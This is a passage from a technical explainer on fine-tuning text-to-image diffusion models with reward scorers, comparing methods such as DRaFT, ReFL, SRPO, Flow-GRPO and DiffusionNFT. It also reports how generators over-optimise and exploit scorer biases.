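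There is better evidence for combining pickers. Choosing by the average rank from three pickers earned the highest grades in the DrawBench test, although in the table above it did worse than ImageReward alone on colour, shape and texture, where including the aesthetic predictor hurt the results. Zhang and colleagues used one classifier to supply gradients during denoising and another to choose among the results, so a picture that exploits an error in one must still score well on the other. In an ImageNet test with eight candidates, a third classifier recognised the requested class in 49.2% of the pictures, compared with 35.8% when one classifier did both jobs.

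Stronger pickers also help, but the scoring method must be fine enough to separate similar drafts. When Rawal and colleagues had a vision-language model grade drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts produced a tie for first place, and for roughly 30% at least 20 drafts shared the top grade. They discarded the lower half and had the model compare the remaining drafts in pairs, which improved the results according to all three of their judges. The benefit of simply using a larger picker is less certain. In one of Bhatnagar's checks, people found that a picker with 38 billion parameters chose a correct picture 4.3 percentage points more often than the one with eight billion. But the difference was less than one point when measured by the automatic judges and averaged over all possible sets of 16 pictures, so part of that gain may have been luck.

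## Training the generator with the scorer's gradient

Instead of generating many pictures for every prompt, as best-of-N does, a developer can fine-tune the generator once so that a single draw tends to score higher. One family of methods does this with the scorer's gradient, which ReNO also uses to adjust the starting noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient has 786,432 entries, one for each colour value. Each entry gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed. Policy-gradient methods use only the scores, one per picture, so they have to infer this by comparing many pictures.

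Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. DDPO, an early policy-gradient method, needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach 7.4 on the ten-point scale. The paper's method, DRaFT, which uses the scorer's gradient, raised the score more than 200 times faster.

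The score must vary smoothly with the pixels. The number of clocks detected in a picture does not, but the detector's confidence in each detection does. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores and bounding-box sizes to train a generator to leave people out of pictures of a farmers' market.

### Working back from the score to the weights

Suppose the sampler takes N steps of size h. Write z₀ for the starting noise, z_N for the finished latent, D for the decoder and θ for the generator's weights. Each step is

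z_{k+1} = z_k + h·v_θ(z_k, t_k, c),

and the aim is to maximise J(θ) = E[r(D(z_N), c)], the average score over prompts and starting noises. Neither the prompts nor the noises depend on θ, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients for single pictures. The chain rule gives each of these, working backwards:

1. Differentiate the score with respect to the pixels.
2. Pass the result back through the decoder. This gives g_N, the gradient with respect to the finished latent.
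3. Pass it back through the sampler, one step at a time: g_k = (I + h·A_k)ᵀ·g_{k+1}. The matrix A_k, a Jacobian, holds the rate at which each number in the network's prediction at step k changes with each number in its input.
4. Add up the effect on the weights: ∇_θ r = h·Σ_k B_kᵀ·g_{k+1}, where B_k holds the rates at which the prediction at step k changes with each weight.

The developer averages this over a batch of pictures and moves the weights a little way along it.

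Steps 3 and 4 need the intermediate results of every layer of the network at every sampling step. Storing them for 50 sampling steps takes about 50 times as much memory as storing them for one. The repeated multiplication in step 3 also makes the gradient unstable. If each matrix lengthened the gradient by 10%, it would be 117 times as long after 50 sampling steps; if each shortened it by 10%, it would be about a two-hundredth as long. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew as they passed through more sampling steps. Beyond 30 steps, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the one from the last step alone.

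### Using only the last steps

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, avoids sending the gradient back through the long chain of sampling steps. It runs a 40-step sampler, storing nothing for the gradient, until a randomly chosen step among the last ten. It then predicts the finished picture directly from that step and scores the prediction, so the gradient passes through the network only once. Predictions this late are clear enough for ImageReward to judge. ReFL also keeps training the generator in the ordinary way on 625,000 captioned web pictures. This second loss is an anchor, a term that keeps the generator near its starting point or near real data. On real users' prompts, people preferred ReFL's pictures to the base model's in 58.8% of comparisons.

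In its original form, DRaFT runs the backward pass through the whole chain, and it saves memory with gradient checkpointing and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Gradient checkpointing stores only the latent at each step and recomputes the layers' results during the backward pass. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and changes each adapted layer's weight matrix from W to W + BA, training only B and A, which are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. AlignProp, which Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues also published in 2023, uses both techniques but stops the backward pass at a random point in the chain.

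Clark and colleagues found that truncating the chain worked better than using all of it. DRaFT-K passes the gradient through only the last K steps. After training on HPSv2 scores, they obtained these averages on its test prompts (multiplied by 100):

| Generator | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.0 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 30.3 |
| DRaFT-10 | 34.3 |
| DRaFT-5 | 35.0 |
| DRaFT-1 | 34.7 |
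| DRaFT-LV | 35.4 |
| ReFL | 34.3 |

DRaFT-LV differentiates only the last step, but computes several gradients from each picture. It repeatedly adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture and removes it with the network, then combines the gradients. With two such repeats, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1 and used roughly 10% more computation.

DRaFT-1 computes gradients at one sampling step, but it changes the whole process because the sampler uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched the adapters on for only the last few steps, the pictures hardly changed. The adapters had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

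Xu and colleagues had reported the opposite, that last-step training is very unstable, which is why ReFL picks its step at random. Neither paper explains the disagreement. Clark and colleagues limited the size of their gradients, but this had almost no effect on DRaFT-1, so the cause must be some other difference between the two set-ups.

### Reaching the early steps

Early steps fix the layout, so training on the last few should barely improve a score that depends on layout. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with a score for mirror symmetry. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp all failed to learn it, with errors between 0.73 and 0.78. Their method, DRTune, had an error of 0.06.

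DRTune treats each step's input as a constant during the backward pass, an operation known as a stop-gradient. The matrices A_k then disappear from step 3. In the flow sampler above, every step receives the same signal g_N, and the update becomes

∇_θ r ≈ h·Σ_{k in S} B_kᵀ·g_N,

where S is a small set of evenly spaced steps. (In a diffusion sampler, each step also multiplies the signal by a known number.) The approximation ignores how a change at one step alters the network's later predictions. In return, nothing explodes, and the computer can skip the steps outside S. Wu and colleagues trained five steps out of 50.

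The benefit was much smaller for preference scorers. With equal computing time, DRTune reached 40.6 on HPSv2.1, compared with 39.4 for the better of two ReFL settings, and the two methods scored almost the same on PickScore. Preference scorers seem to reward qualities that late steps can supply.

Wu and colleagues then applied DRTune to SDXL, the leading open generator of 2023, with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. In a study with 400 prompts, people preferred the tuned version to SDXL 69% of the time. They preferred it to Midjourney v5.2 only 37% of the time, so the claim of comparable quality in the paper's abstract is generous.

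Both the generator and the method have since been surpassed. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, retested the older methods on three newer generators. On the newest, FLUX.2-Klein-base, DRTune raised the HPSv2.1 score from 28.7 to 41.2, less than ReFL's 42.7. The best version of their own method, FlowBP, reached 43.9.

FlowBP first runs the whole sampler without gradients and saves every state. It then reruns a few steps from the saved states with gradients switched on. It therefore scores the exact finished picture, whereas ReFL and DRTune score a one-step estimate of it. Apart from this, one variant uses the same sum as DRTune. Two others let some gradient pass between an early and a late part of the chain. This idea comes from LeapAlign, a slightly older method that replaces the chain with two long jumps. HPSv2.1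 was used for both training and evaluation, but GenEval, an independent check, gave similar results. FLUX.1-dev passed GenEval 63.3% of the time before training, 66.8% after DRTune, 68.3% after DRaFT-LV and 69.9% after the best FlowBP variant.

Other recent methods turn the gradient into a target for ordinary regression. Adjoint Matching (2025) aims for the reward-tilted distribution rather than the highest average score. It carries the score's gradient back to each noisy state and trains the network to match the result. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a version that trains up to four times faster.

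Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, simplify this further. Their method, SERF, generates a picture x₁, computes the gradient g of its score once, and blends the picture with fresh noise x₀ at several levels, as in ordinary training. At each level it minimises

‖v_θ(xₜ, t, c) − v_base(xₜ, t, c) − β·g‖².

The network learns to predict what the base model would, plus a push towards a higher score, with β setting the strength of the push. Like DRTune, SERF uses g unchanged at every noise level. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with SERF took about three GPU-hours, while Adjoint Matching took roughly 13 times as long to reach a comparable gain. Clark and colleagues had also tried reusing one gradient for several noisy copies and found the training unstable. SERF's anchor to the base model's prediction may prevent this instability, although the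 two methods differ in other ways.

### SRPO: changing the score as well as the path

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan team, combined a new route to the early steps with a new score. The route, Direct-Align, starts from a finished picture x₁ and adds noise x₀ that the program remembers. The network's own noise estimate, n_θ, then accounts for only a small part Δ of the noise to be removed, and the remembered noise accounts for the rest:

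x̂₁ = [xₜ − Δ·n_θ − (1 − t − Δ)·x₀] / t.

If n_θ were perfect, this would return x₁ exactly. Because Δ is small, even a poor estimate at an early, noisy step gives a recognisable picture that the scorer can evaluate.

SRPO scores each picture twice, once with words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted style, and uses the first score minus the second as the new score. The subtraction cancels the effect of any feature that raises both scores equally, such as a colour cast that the scorer rates highly in every picture.

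Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev in several ways with HPSv2.1, and trained annotators rated the pictures for 500 prompts. DanceGRPO is a policy-gradient method.

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent overall | Rated excellent for realism | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 28.9 | 5.3% | 8.2% | – |
| ReFL | 29.8 | 3.1% | 5.5% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 29.6 | 4.7% | 8.3% | 24 |
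| DanceGRPO | 29.7 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 29.4 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 28.9 | 29.4% | 38.9% | 5.3 |

Direct-Align alone did worse than the untrained generator, so nearly all of SRPO's improvement comes from the changed score. SRPO did not change the generator's ordinary HPSv2.1 score. Training for realism naturally helps on a test that rates realism, but adding realism words to the untrained generator's prompts did not have the same effect.

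The weak results for ReFL and DRaFT-LV should be treated with some caution. Shen and colleagues used their own implementations of both methods, which raised the HPSv2.1 score by about one point. Wang and colleagues raised it by about nine points with the same methods on the same generator.

### Do gradients make a scorer easier to exploit?

In Clark and colleagues' animal experiment, the pictures improved at first but lost variety with further training, until the generator produced nearly identical high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling 95% of the scorer's units during training did not prevent this. Adding a reward for differences between pictures increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

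Critics of gradient training can point to a reason for this. Every scorer overrates some pictures. A policy-gradient method has to draw such a picture by chance before it can reinforce it, whereas the gradient points towards it from the start. Clark and colleagues showed the effect by training a generator, given the prompt "mouse", to make pictures that an image classifier would label as a cat. The animals kept the shape of a mouse but acquired the texture of a cat, because the gradient exploited the classifier's reliance on texture.

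Direct comparisons give the argument only partial support. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score. ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but their pictures became much less varied and matched the prompts much less well. DDPO's pictures also lost variety quickly, and it never reached a comparable score. In Shen and colleagues' test, DanceGRPO and the two older gradient methods ended with almost the same HPSv2.1 score. People rated all three below the original generator overall, with DanceGRPO between the other two.

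Kang and colleagues also compared methods that could query the aesthetic predictor only a limited number of times. The gradient methods had to learn an approximation of the predictor and differentiate the approximation instead. All the methods penalised distance from the base model.

| Method | Uses gradients | Aesthetic score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 6.63 | −1.35 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | yes | 7.80 | −1.69 |
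| SQDF-Bootstrap | yes | 7.87 | 1.14 |

SQDF, Kang and colleagues' own method, gives early steps less weight and reuses pictures from earlier in training, which helps to preserve variety. PPO lowered the ImageReward score almost as much as SEIKO did, but raised the aesthetic score much less. Training with gradients over-optimises a generator sooner, but these results do not show that it does more harm at a given score.

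The choice of denoising steps to train also affects picture quality. Shen and colleagues trained separate versions on early steps, late steps or all steps, and annotators found oversmoothed or oversaturated pictures most often in the late-step version. Late steps control colour and texture, where scorers have known biases. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. ReFL and DRaFT-1 take their gradients from these late steps.

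Passaro and colleagues compared gradient methods at nearly equal PickScores. The variety of pictures for a single prompt, measured as an average distance, was 0.128 for the base model, 0.095 for SERF and 0.063 for DRaFT-LV. It was lowest for Adjoint Matching, at 0.059, even though that method targets the tilted distribution.

Defenders of gradient training reply that a developer can undo much of the damage. The developer can stop early, at a checkpoint saved before the pictures deteriorated, or multiply the adapter's correction BA by a number α below one, so that a layer uses W + αBA. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the fully trained one, and intermediate values blend the two smoothly. The developer can choose α without retraining.

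Clark and colleagues tested both remedies, and a penalty on distance from the base model, by training on HPSv2 and judging with PickScore. At a given HPSv2 score, scaling the adapter kept PickScore highest. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because both scorers are built on CLIP and may share some errors. Wu and colleagues used early stopping and an adapter weight of 0.7 for their version of SDXL, but its advantage over the original was still smallest on photographs. They suspected that bias in the scorer was the cause.

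## Training the generator from scored samples

Many useful scorers, like the object detector that counts clocks, do not supply a gradient. Text-recognition software returns a string of letters, and a vision-language model rented from another company returns only its answer, because the company keeps the weights. Methods that need only the score can use all of these. They generate pictures, score them, and train the generator to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can run on a different machine because training does not require backpropagating through it.

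Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, showed that very different measures can serve as rewards. One was the size of the picture's file after JPEG compression, which a user can't ask for in a prompt because captions rarely mention file size. For another, a vision-language model described each picture, and a second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained.

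The reward can also come from the generator itself. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) adds noise to a generated picture and measures how well the generator identifies that noise with and without the prompt. If the picture shows what the prompt describes, the prompt should help the generator identify the noise. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this comparison as the only reward raised the accuracy of lettering in its pictures from 0.63 to 0.70, but raised its GenEval score only from 0.69 to 0.71.

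### Fine-tuning on the best pictures

The simplest method is RAFT, short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RAFT*. It repeats three operations:

1. Draw K pictures for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the generator on the kept pictures in the ordinary way, as if they were captioned photographs.

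Ordinary training moves a generator towards the distribution of its training pictures, which here is the best-of-K distribution, K·u^(K−1) times the generator's own. If the training fitted this distribution perfectly, one draw from the new generator would be as good as the best of K draws from the old one. The next round would keep the best of K draws from the new generator, each already equivalent to the best of K original draws, so the result would match best-of-K². After m rounds it would match best-of-K^m. In the earlier example, where the base model makes the higher-scoring type B 30% of the time, one round with K = 4 would raise B's share to 76%. A second would raise it to 99.7%, the same as picking the best of 16 draws from the base model.

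Actual training falls short of this, because the generator sees a limited number of prompts and never fits the selected pictures exactly. Selection also works only on what the generator already produces, so fine-tuning on a fixed set of the base model's pictures can only teach the generator to imitate good examples within the base model's range, as Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *DPOK*. They add that such training often makes pictures oversaturated or less realistic. RAFT reduces the problem by drawing new pictures in every round.

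Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 256 by 256 pixels, a resolution at which that generator draws poorly. The prompts were ten names, such as "cat" and "truck", and the reward was the LAION aesthetic score. RAFT raised the score from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes on one processor. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method from Black and colleagues, reached similar scores in 415 minutes. The test was easy because the generator could already draw these subjects well at a higher resolution.

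RAFT has practical advantages too. Generation, scoring and fine-tuning are separate stages, so only one large model needs to be in memory at a time. Like best-of-N, the method is unaffected by the scale of the scores. Developers can also check the selected pictures before training on them, and may notice if the scorer has started to reward something odd.

A related method, reward-weighted regression, keeps all the pictures and multiplies each one's training loss by exp(λ·r), which makes the reward-tilted distribution the target. Black and colleagues object that the theory behind this weighting assumes training on the exact log-likelihood of each picture, but the denoising loss only bounds that likelihood. A network that minimised the weighted loss perfectly would still reproduce the tilted distribution, so the objection applies to real training, which stops well before that point. In their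 experiments, DDPO clearly beat several rounds of reward-weighted regression.

### Learning from the worst pictures as well

RAFT throws away K − 1 pictures out of every K, and with them the information about what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), first developed for language models, trains on pairs with one better and one worse output. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, it starts from the reward-tilted distribution p∗. Taking logarithms of the definition of p∗, with β = 1/λ, gives

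r(x, c) = β·log[p∗(x | c) / p_base(x | c)] + β·log Z.

A score therefore corresponds to a ratio between two generators. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model removes Z, which is the same for both pictures. What remains is a loss that contains no scorer:

loss = −log σ(β·log[p_θ(x_w) / p_base(x_w)] − β·log[p_θ(x_l) / p_base(x_l)]),

where x_w is the better picture, x_l is the worse one, and p_θ is the generator in training. Both pictures belong to the same prompt.

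Nobody can easily compute the probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both pictures and measures the squared error e of the network's prediction for each. With κ standing for β times the number of steps and a weight for the noise level, the loss becomes

−log σ(−κ·[(e_θ(x_w) − e_base(x_w)) − (e_θ(x_l) − e_base(x_l))]).

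The loss falls when the network improves on the base model more for the better picture than for the worse one, x_l. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can also fall when the network gets worse at both pictures, provided the network gets worse at x_l faster.

Diffusion-DPO was designed for pairs of pictures that people have judged. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that, unlike the usual reinforcement learning pipeline, the method does not require training a separate scorer whose flaws the generator could exploit, or an unstable stage that needs new samples for every update. A developer who has a scorer can also produce pairs without human judges by generating a group of pictures for a prompt and labelling the highest-scoring one x_w and the lowest-scoring one x_l. This supplies as many pairs as the developer has the compute to generate, but it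 brings the scorer's mistakes back into training.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

RAFT and DPO treat the generator as a machine that produces whole pictures. DDPO and DPOK, both from May 2023, instead use reinforcement learning and treat each denoising step as a decision. The state is the half-finished picture, the prompt and the time step, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when the scorer rates the finished picture.

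This view helps because the probability of a single step is easy to calculate. At each step, the usual diffusion sampler computes a mean μ_θ and adds random noise of size s:

z_{k+1} = μ_θ(z_k, c) + s·ε.

The next latent therefore follows a bell curve around μ_θ, and

log p_θ(z_{k+1} | z_k, c) = −‖z_{k+1} − μ_θ(z_k, c)‖² / (2s²) + constant.

The probability of the whole path from noise to picture is the product of the step probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum. The average score J is the sum over all possible paths of each path's probability times its score. Only the probability depends on the weights, and the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. This gives

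∇_θ J = E[r(x, c)·Σ_k ∇_θ log p_θ(z_{k+1} | z_k, c)].

The score serves only as a multiplier, so training doesn't require its gradient. Unlike the gradient methods, training can also handle the steps one at a time, without backpropagating through a long chain of them.

The formula also shows why such methods need so many pictures. Differentiating the log-probability of a step gives an update that moves μ_θ in the direction of the random noise the sampler added. Training makes those random changes more likely if the finished picture scores well and less likely if it scores badly. With ten steps and a latent of 16,384 numbers, the sampler draws about 164,000 random numbers per picture, but the picture receives only one score. Most of the changes had nothing to do with the result, and their effects cancel only when the developer averages over many pictures.

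Generating the pictures takes most of the time, so DDPO can make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the pictures no longer come from the current generator, so DDPO multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. This correction becomes unreliable when the ratio is too far from one, so DDPO ignores changes that would push it that far.

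DPOK adds the KL penalty for moving away from the base model. The KL divergence between the two generators' finished pictures has no usable formula, but Fan and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. At each step, both generators sample from bell curves with the same spread s, so the divergence is ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2s²), the squared distance between their predicted means divided by 2s².

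### Adding noise to a flow sampler

Because the standard flow sampler adds no noise at its steps, there is no bell curve, no useful probability to differentiate and no variation between decisions to learn from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by changing the sampler during training. Their step is

z_{k+1} = z_k + h·[v − σ²/(2(1 − t))·(z_k − t·v)] + σ·√h·ε,

where h is the step size, v is the network's predicted direction and ε is fresh noise. The term z_k − t·v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the blend. At each step, the sampler removes a little extra of the old noise and adds new noise in its place, with σ controlling how much. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of conversion for selection. It preserves the distribution of half-finished pictures exactly only in the limit of small steps.

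DanceGRPO, which Xue and colleagues published in the same month, also converts the sampler in this way and covers both images and video.

Flow-GRPO sets the noise level to σ = a·√((1 − t)/t), which is large in the early steps and falls to zero at the end. With a = 0.1, the pictures in a group varied too little and training was slow. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, but still larger values eventually ruined the pictures, and all of them received a reward of zero.

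Liu and colleagues also found that training pictures don't need to look good. They used 10 sampling steps during training and 40 afterwards. The 10-step pictures had visible colour drift and blurred detail, but the scorer could still rank them against one another. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

### From four scores to an update

Some prompts are easier than others, so a raw score is a poor multiplier. A picture with a score of 0.7 might be a triumph for one prompt and a failure for another. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from language-model training, therefore draws a group of G pictures for the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The advantage of picture i is

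A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Flow-GRPO's counting reward is one minus the relative error in the count. For the prompt "a photo of four clocks", a picture with three clocks scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A group of four pictures showing four, three, two and one clocks would score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Clocks in the picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
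|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The generator learns to repeat the decisions that produced the first two pictures and to avoid those that produced the last two. If all four had shown three clocks, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the group.

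Dividing by the group's own standard deviation can magnify small differences between scores. Four scores of 0.700, 0.675, 0.650 and 0.625 would produce the same advantages as the scores of the four clock pictures, although the differences are ten times smaller and may be scorer error. Lee and colleagues point out that Flow-GRPO's code, unlike the formula in the paper, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.5, the clock pictures would have advantages of 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, and the closely spaced group would have advantages one-tenth as large.

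The advantage then multiplies the probability ratio for each step k of picture i,

ρ_ik = p_θ(z_{k+1} | z_k, c) / p_old(z_{k+1} | z_k, c),

where p_old is the generator that drew the pictures. GRPO maximises the average over pictures and steps of

min(ρ_ik·A_i, clip(ρ_ik, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A_i) − β·KL_ik.

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − δ to 1 + δ with the nearer end of the range. If δ = 0.1, the objective for the picture with four clocks rises as ρ grows from 1 to 1.1 and then stays flat, so there is no gradient to make that step still more likely. For the picture with one clock, the objective stops rising once ρ has fallen to 0.9. If an update moves a ratio in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves the gradient that corrects it. The clip limits how far a single batch can move the generator, while the KL term limits how far it can drift from the base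 model over the whole run. GRPO-Guard, a later variant, changes the clipping to restrain over-optimisation.

### Results of Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts in GenEval's style, generating pictures in groups of 24 and scoring them with GenEval's detector. They removed any training prompt that matched a test prompt.

| Test | Before training | After training |
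|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| GenEval with 20 kinds of object not used in training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, flat spatial relations | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The headline figure comes from training on the same measure that the test uses, much as VILA-Judge's did. The lower rows are better evidence that the generator learned something general, because it had never trained on pictures of five or six objects, and T2I-CompBench++ uses different objects and checks. Lee and colleagues tested the public versions of both models and found a somewhat smaller gain, with the GenEval score rising from 0.69 before training to 0.94 after.

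With text-recognition software as the scorer, the accuracy of lettering rose from 59% to 92%. Picture quality on other prompts changed little in both runs, but this depended on the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues also compared training rules while keeping the groups of pictures the same: Flow-GRPO, fine-tuning on the best picture (as RAFT does), reward weighting, and DPO on the best and worst pictures. Flow-GRPO did best by a wide margin, both on GenEval's reward and on PickScore. DPO with regularly refreshed pictures came second, and reward weighting did not improve as training went on. RAFT's fifty-fold speed advantage over DDPO is therefore unlikely to carry over to harder tasks, though in each of these comparisons the paper's own method did best.

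Flow-GRPO applies the same advantage to every step of a picture, even though the early steps fix the layout and the late ones the detail. If a picture has the right number of clocks but ugly colours, the steps that placed the clocks are penalised too. A survey by Liu and colleagues counts more than 200 papers that had built on Flow-GRPO by early 2026, and many address this problem. TreeGRPO lets several pictures share their first steps and then branch, so any difference in score must come from the steps after the branch. It trains 2.4 times faster than without branching. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step, so it is clear which decision to credit. DenseGRPO scores a preview after each step and credits that step with the change in score.

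Generating the groups is still slow. In the SRPO experiments, DanceGRPO took 30 times as long as ReFL. In *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid adding noise to the sampler. Instead, during training, they randomly prevent some parts of the picture from influencing others inside the network. They then compare two pictures generated with everything else the same, so any difference in score comes from these random choices. On a video generator, a complete run of their method took 25.4 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO needed 75.4 and DanceGRPO 102.3 to reach the checkpoints used for comparison.

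### Training on the forward noising process

DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2025, does not use step probabilities. It generates a group of pictures with any sampler, including the standard deterministic one, and keeps only the finished pictures and their scores. It then adds fresh noise to the pictures, as in ordinary training, and trains the network at randomly chosen noise levels.

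The difficulty is how to learn from a bad picture. Simply raising the network's error on it would have no natural stopping point. DiffusionNFT instead uses two blends of the new network's prediction v_θ and the old one's v_old:

v⁺ = v_old + γ·(v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − γ·(v_θ − v_old).

The first lies on the new network's side of the old prediction and the second is its mirror image. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the loss, which in the notation used here is

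q·‖v⁺ − (x₁ − x₀)‖² + (1 − q)·‖v⁻ − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

Here x₁ is the generated picture and x₀ is the fresh noise. The weight q is the advantage, clipped to [−A_max, A_max] and rescaled to [0, 1]. For the best pictures, q is near 1 and the first term pulls the new prediction towards the picture. For the worst, q is near 0 and the second term pulls the mirror image towards the picture, which pushes the new prediction away from it.

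Writing out the squares shows how far. For one picture and one draw of noise, the loss is smallest when

v_θ − v_old = ((2q − 1)/γ)·(x₁ − x₀ − v_old).

The bracket on the right is the step that would take the old prediction to this picture. The factor 2q − 1 is the clipped advantage divided by A_max. With A_max = 2, the four clock pictures have factors of 0.67, 0.22, −0.22 and −0.67. A picture with an average score has q = 0.5, so its factor is 0 and it does not pull the network in any direction. In real training, the network averages these pulls over all the pictures that could have produced the same noisy blend.

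The method doesn't need a record of the path from noise to picture, and each training example uses a single noise level. But it never identifies which random decision led to the high score, so it cannot assign credit to individual steps the way TreeGRPO does.

### Rubrics as the reward

In May 2026, the Microsoft Lens Team used DiffusionNFT to finish training a generator with 3.8 billion parameters (*Lens*, 2026). The base model followed prompts well, but some of its pictures contained artefacts. The team had GPT-4.1 write ten criteria for each of 8,406 prompts, instead of training a scorer on people's choices. They added to every list a criterion that the picture be coherent and physically plausible. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored each picture against the list for its prompt.

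At every update, the generator made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, or about 207,000 pictures over 180 updates. A commercial model scored them all, and the team could not have used that model's gradients.

The prompts covered ten categories, from people and food to lettering and graphic design, and the team tested whether this breadth mattered. The generator scored 0.916 on GenEval when trained with a quarter of the prompts, 0.920 with half and 0.930 with all of them. Leaving out the lettering prompts lowered the accuracy of words in the picture from 0.869 to 0.832 on one benchmark. Using four times as many prompts added only 1.4 percentage points, but the lettering result suggests that training helps most with the kinds of prompt it includes.

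### Combining scorers in production

A June 2026 report from Alibaba's Qwen team on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL describes three learned scorers for text-to-image generation. All are fine-tuned vision-language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. The first assesses only whether the picture matches the prompt, checking objects and their number before colours, positions and poses. A picture that fails the most important checks gets a low score however well it does on the rest. The second scores composition, lighting and texture. The third scores portraits, checking for wrong finger counts and distorted faces and also rewarding facial attractiveness.

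The scorers return a grade from 1 to 5, but training uses the average of the five grades, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each. A scorer that puts 60% on grade 4 and 40% on grade 5 gives 4.4. This allows finer distinctions than whole grades, which often tie.

The team trained the scorers on people's absolute grades, although most preference datasets record choices between pairs. In a direct comparison, the generator trained with the grade-based scorer made pictures with finer texture and fewer artefacts, though the report supports this with example pictures rather than measurements. Some of the advantage may come from differences in the annotators' instructions. Those who compared pairs had to prioritise how well the picture matched the prompt, while those who gave grades rated only quality and realism.

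To combine the scorers, the team normalises each one's scores within the group before adding them:

A_i = Σ_j w_j·(r_ij − mean_j) / (standard deviation)_j,

where r_ij is the score that scorer j gives to picture i and the weights w_j add up to one. Adding the raw scores would let the scorer with the widest range dominate. The drawback is the one that affects every group-based advantage: if a scorer barely distinguishes between the pictures, normalising enlarges its small differences until they count as much as another scorer's large ones. The weights also depend on the prompt, so the portrait scorer counts for more in pictures of people and the prompt-matching scorer for more in pictures with lettering.

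Before training, the team generated a group of pictures for each candidate prompt and dropped the prompts whose best and worst scores were close, because these prompts would have produced little training signal.

The report calls its training GRPO-based, but the team generated pictures with a deterministic 40-step sampler, which doesn't give the step probabilities that GRPO needs. The update is therefore probably closer to DiffusionNFT's, which the report also describes. When the team trained on all 40 noise levels, the generator exploited the scorers and its pictures deteriorated within a few iterations. The team limited training to some of the levels, mostly noisy ones where the layout forms. This agrees with the SRPO experiments, where training on the late, less noisy steps produced the most oversaturated pictures.

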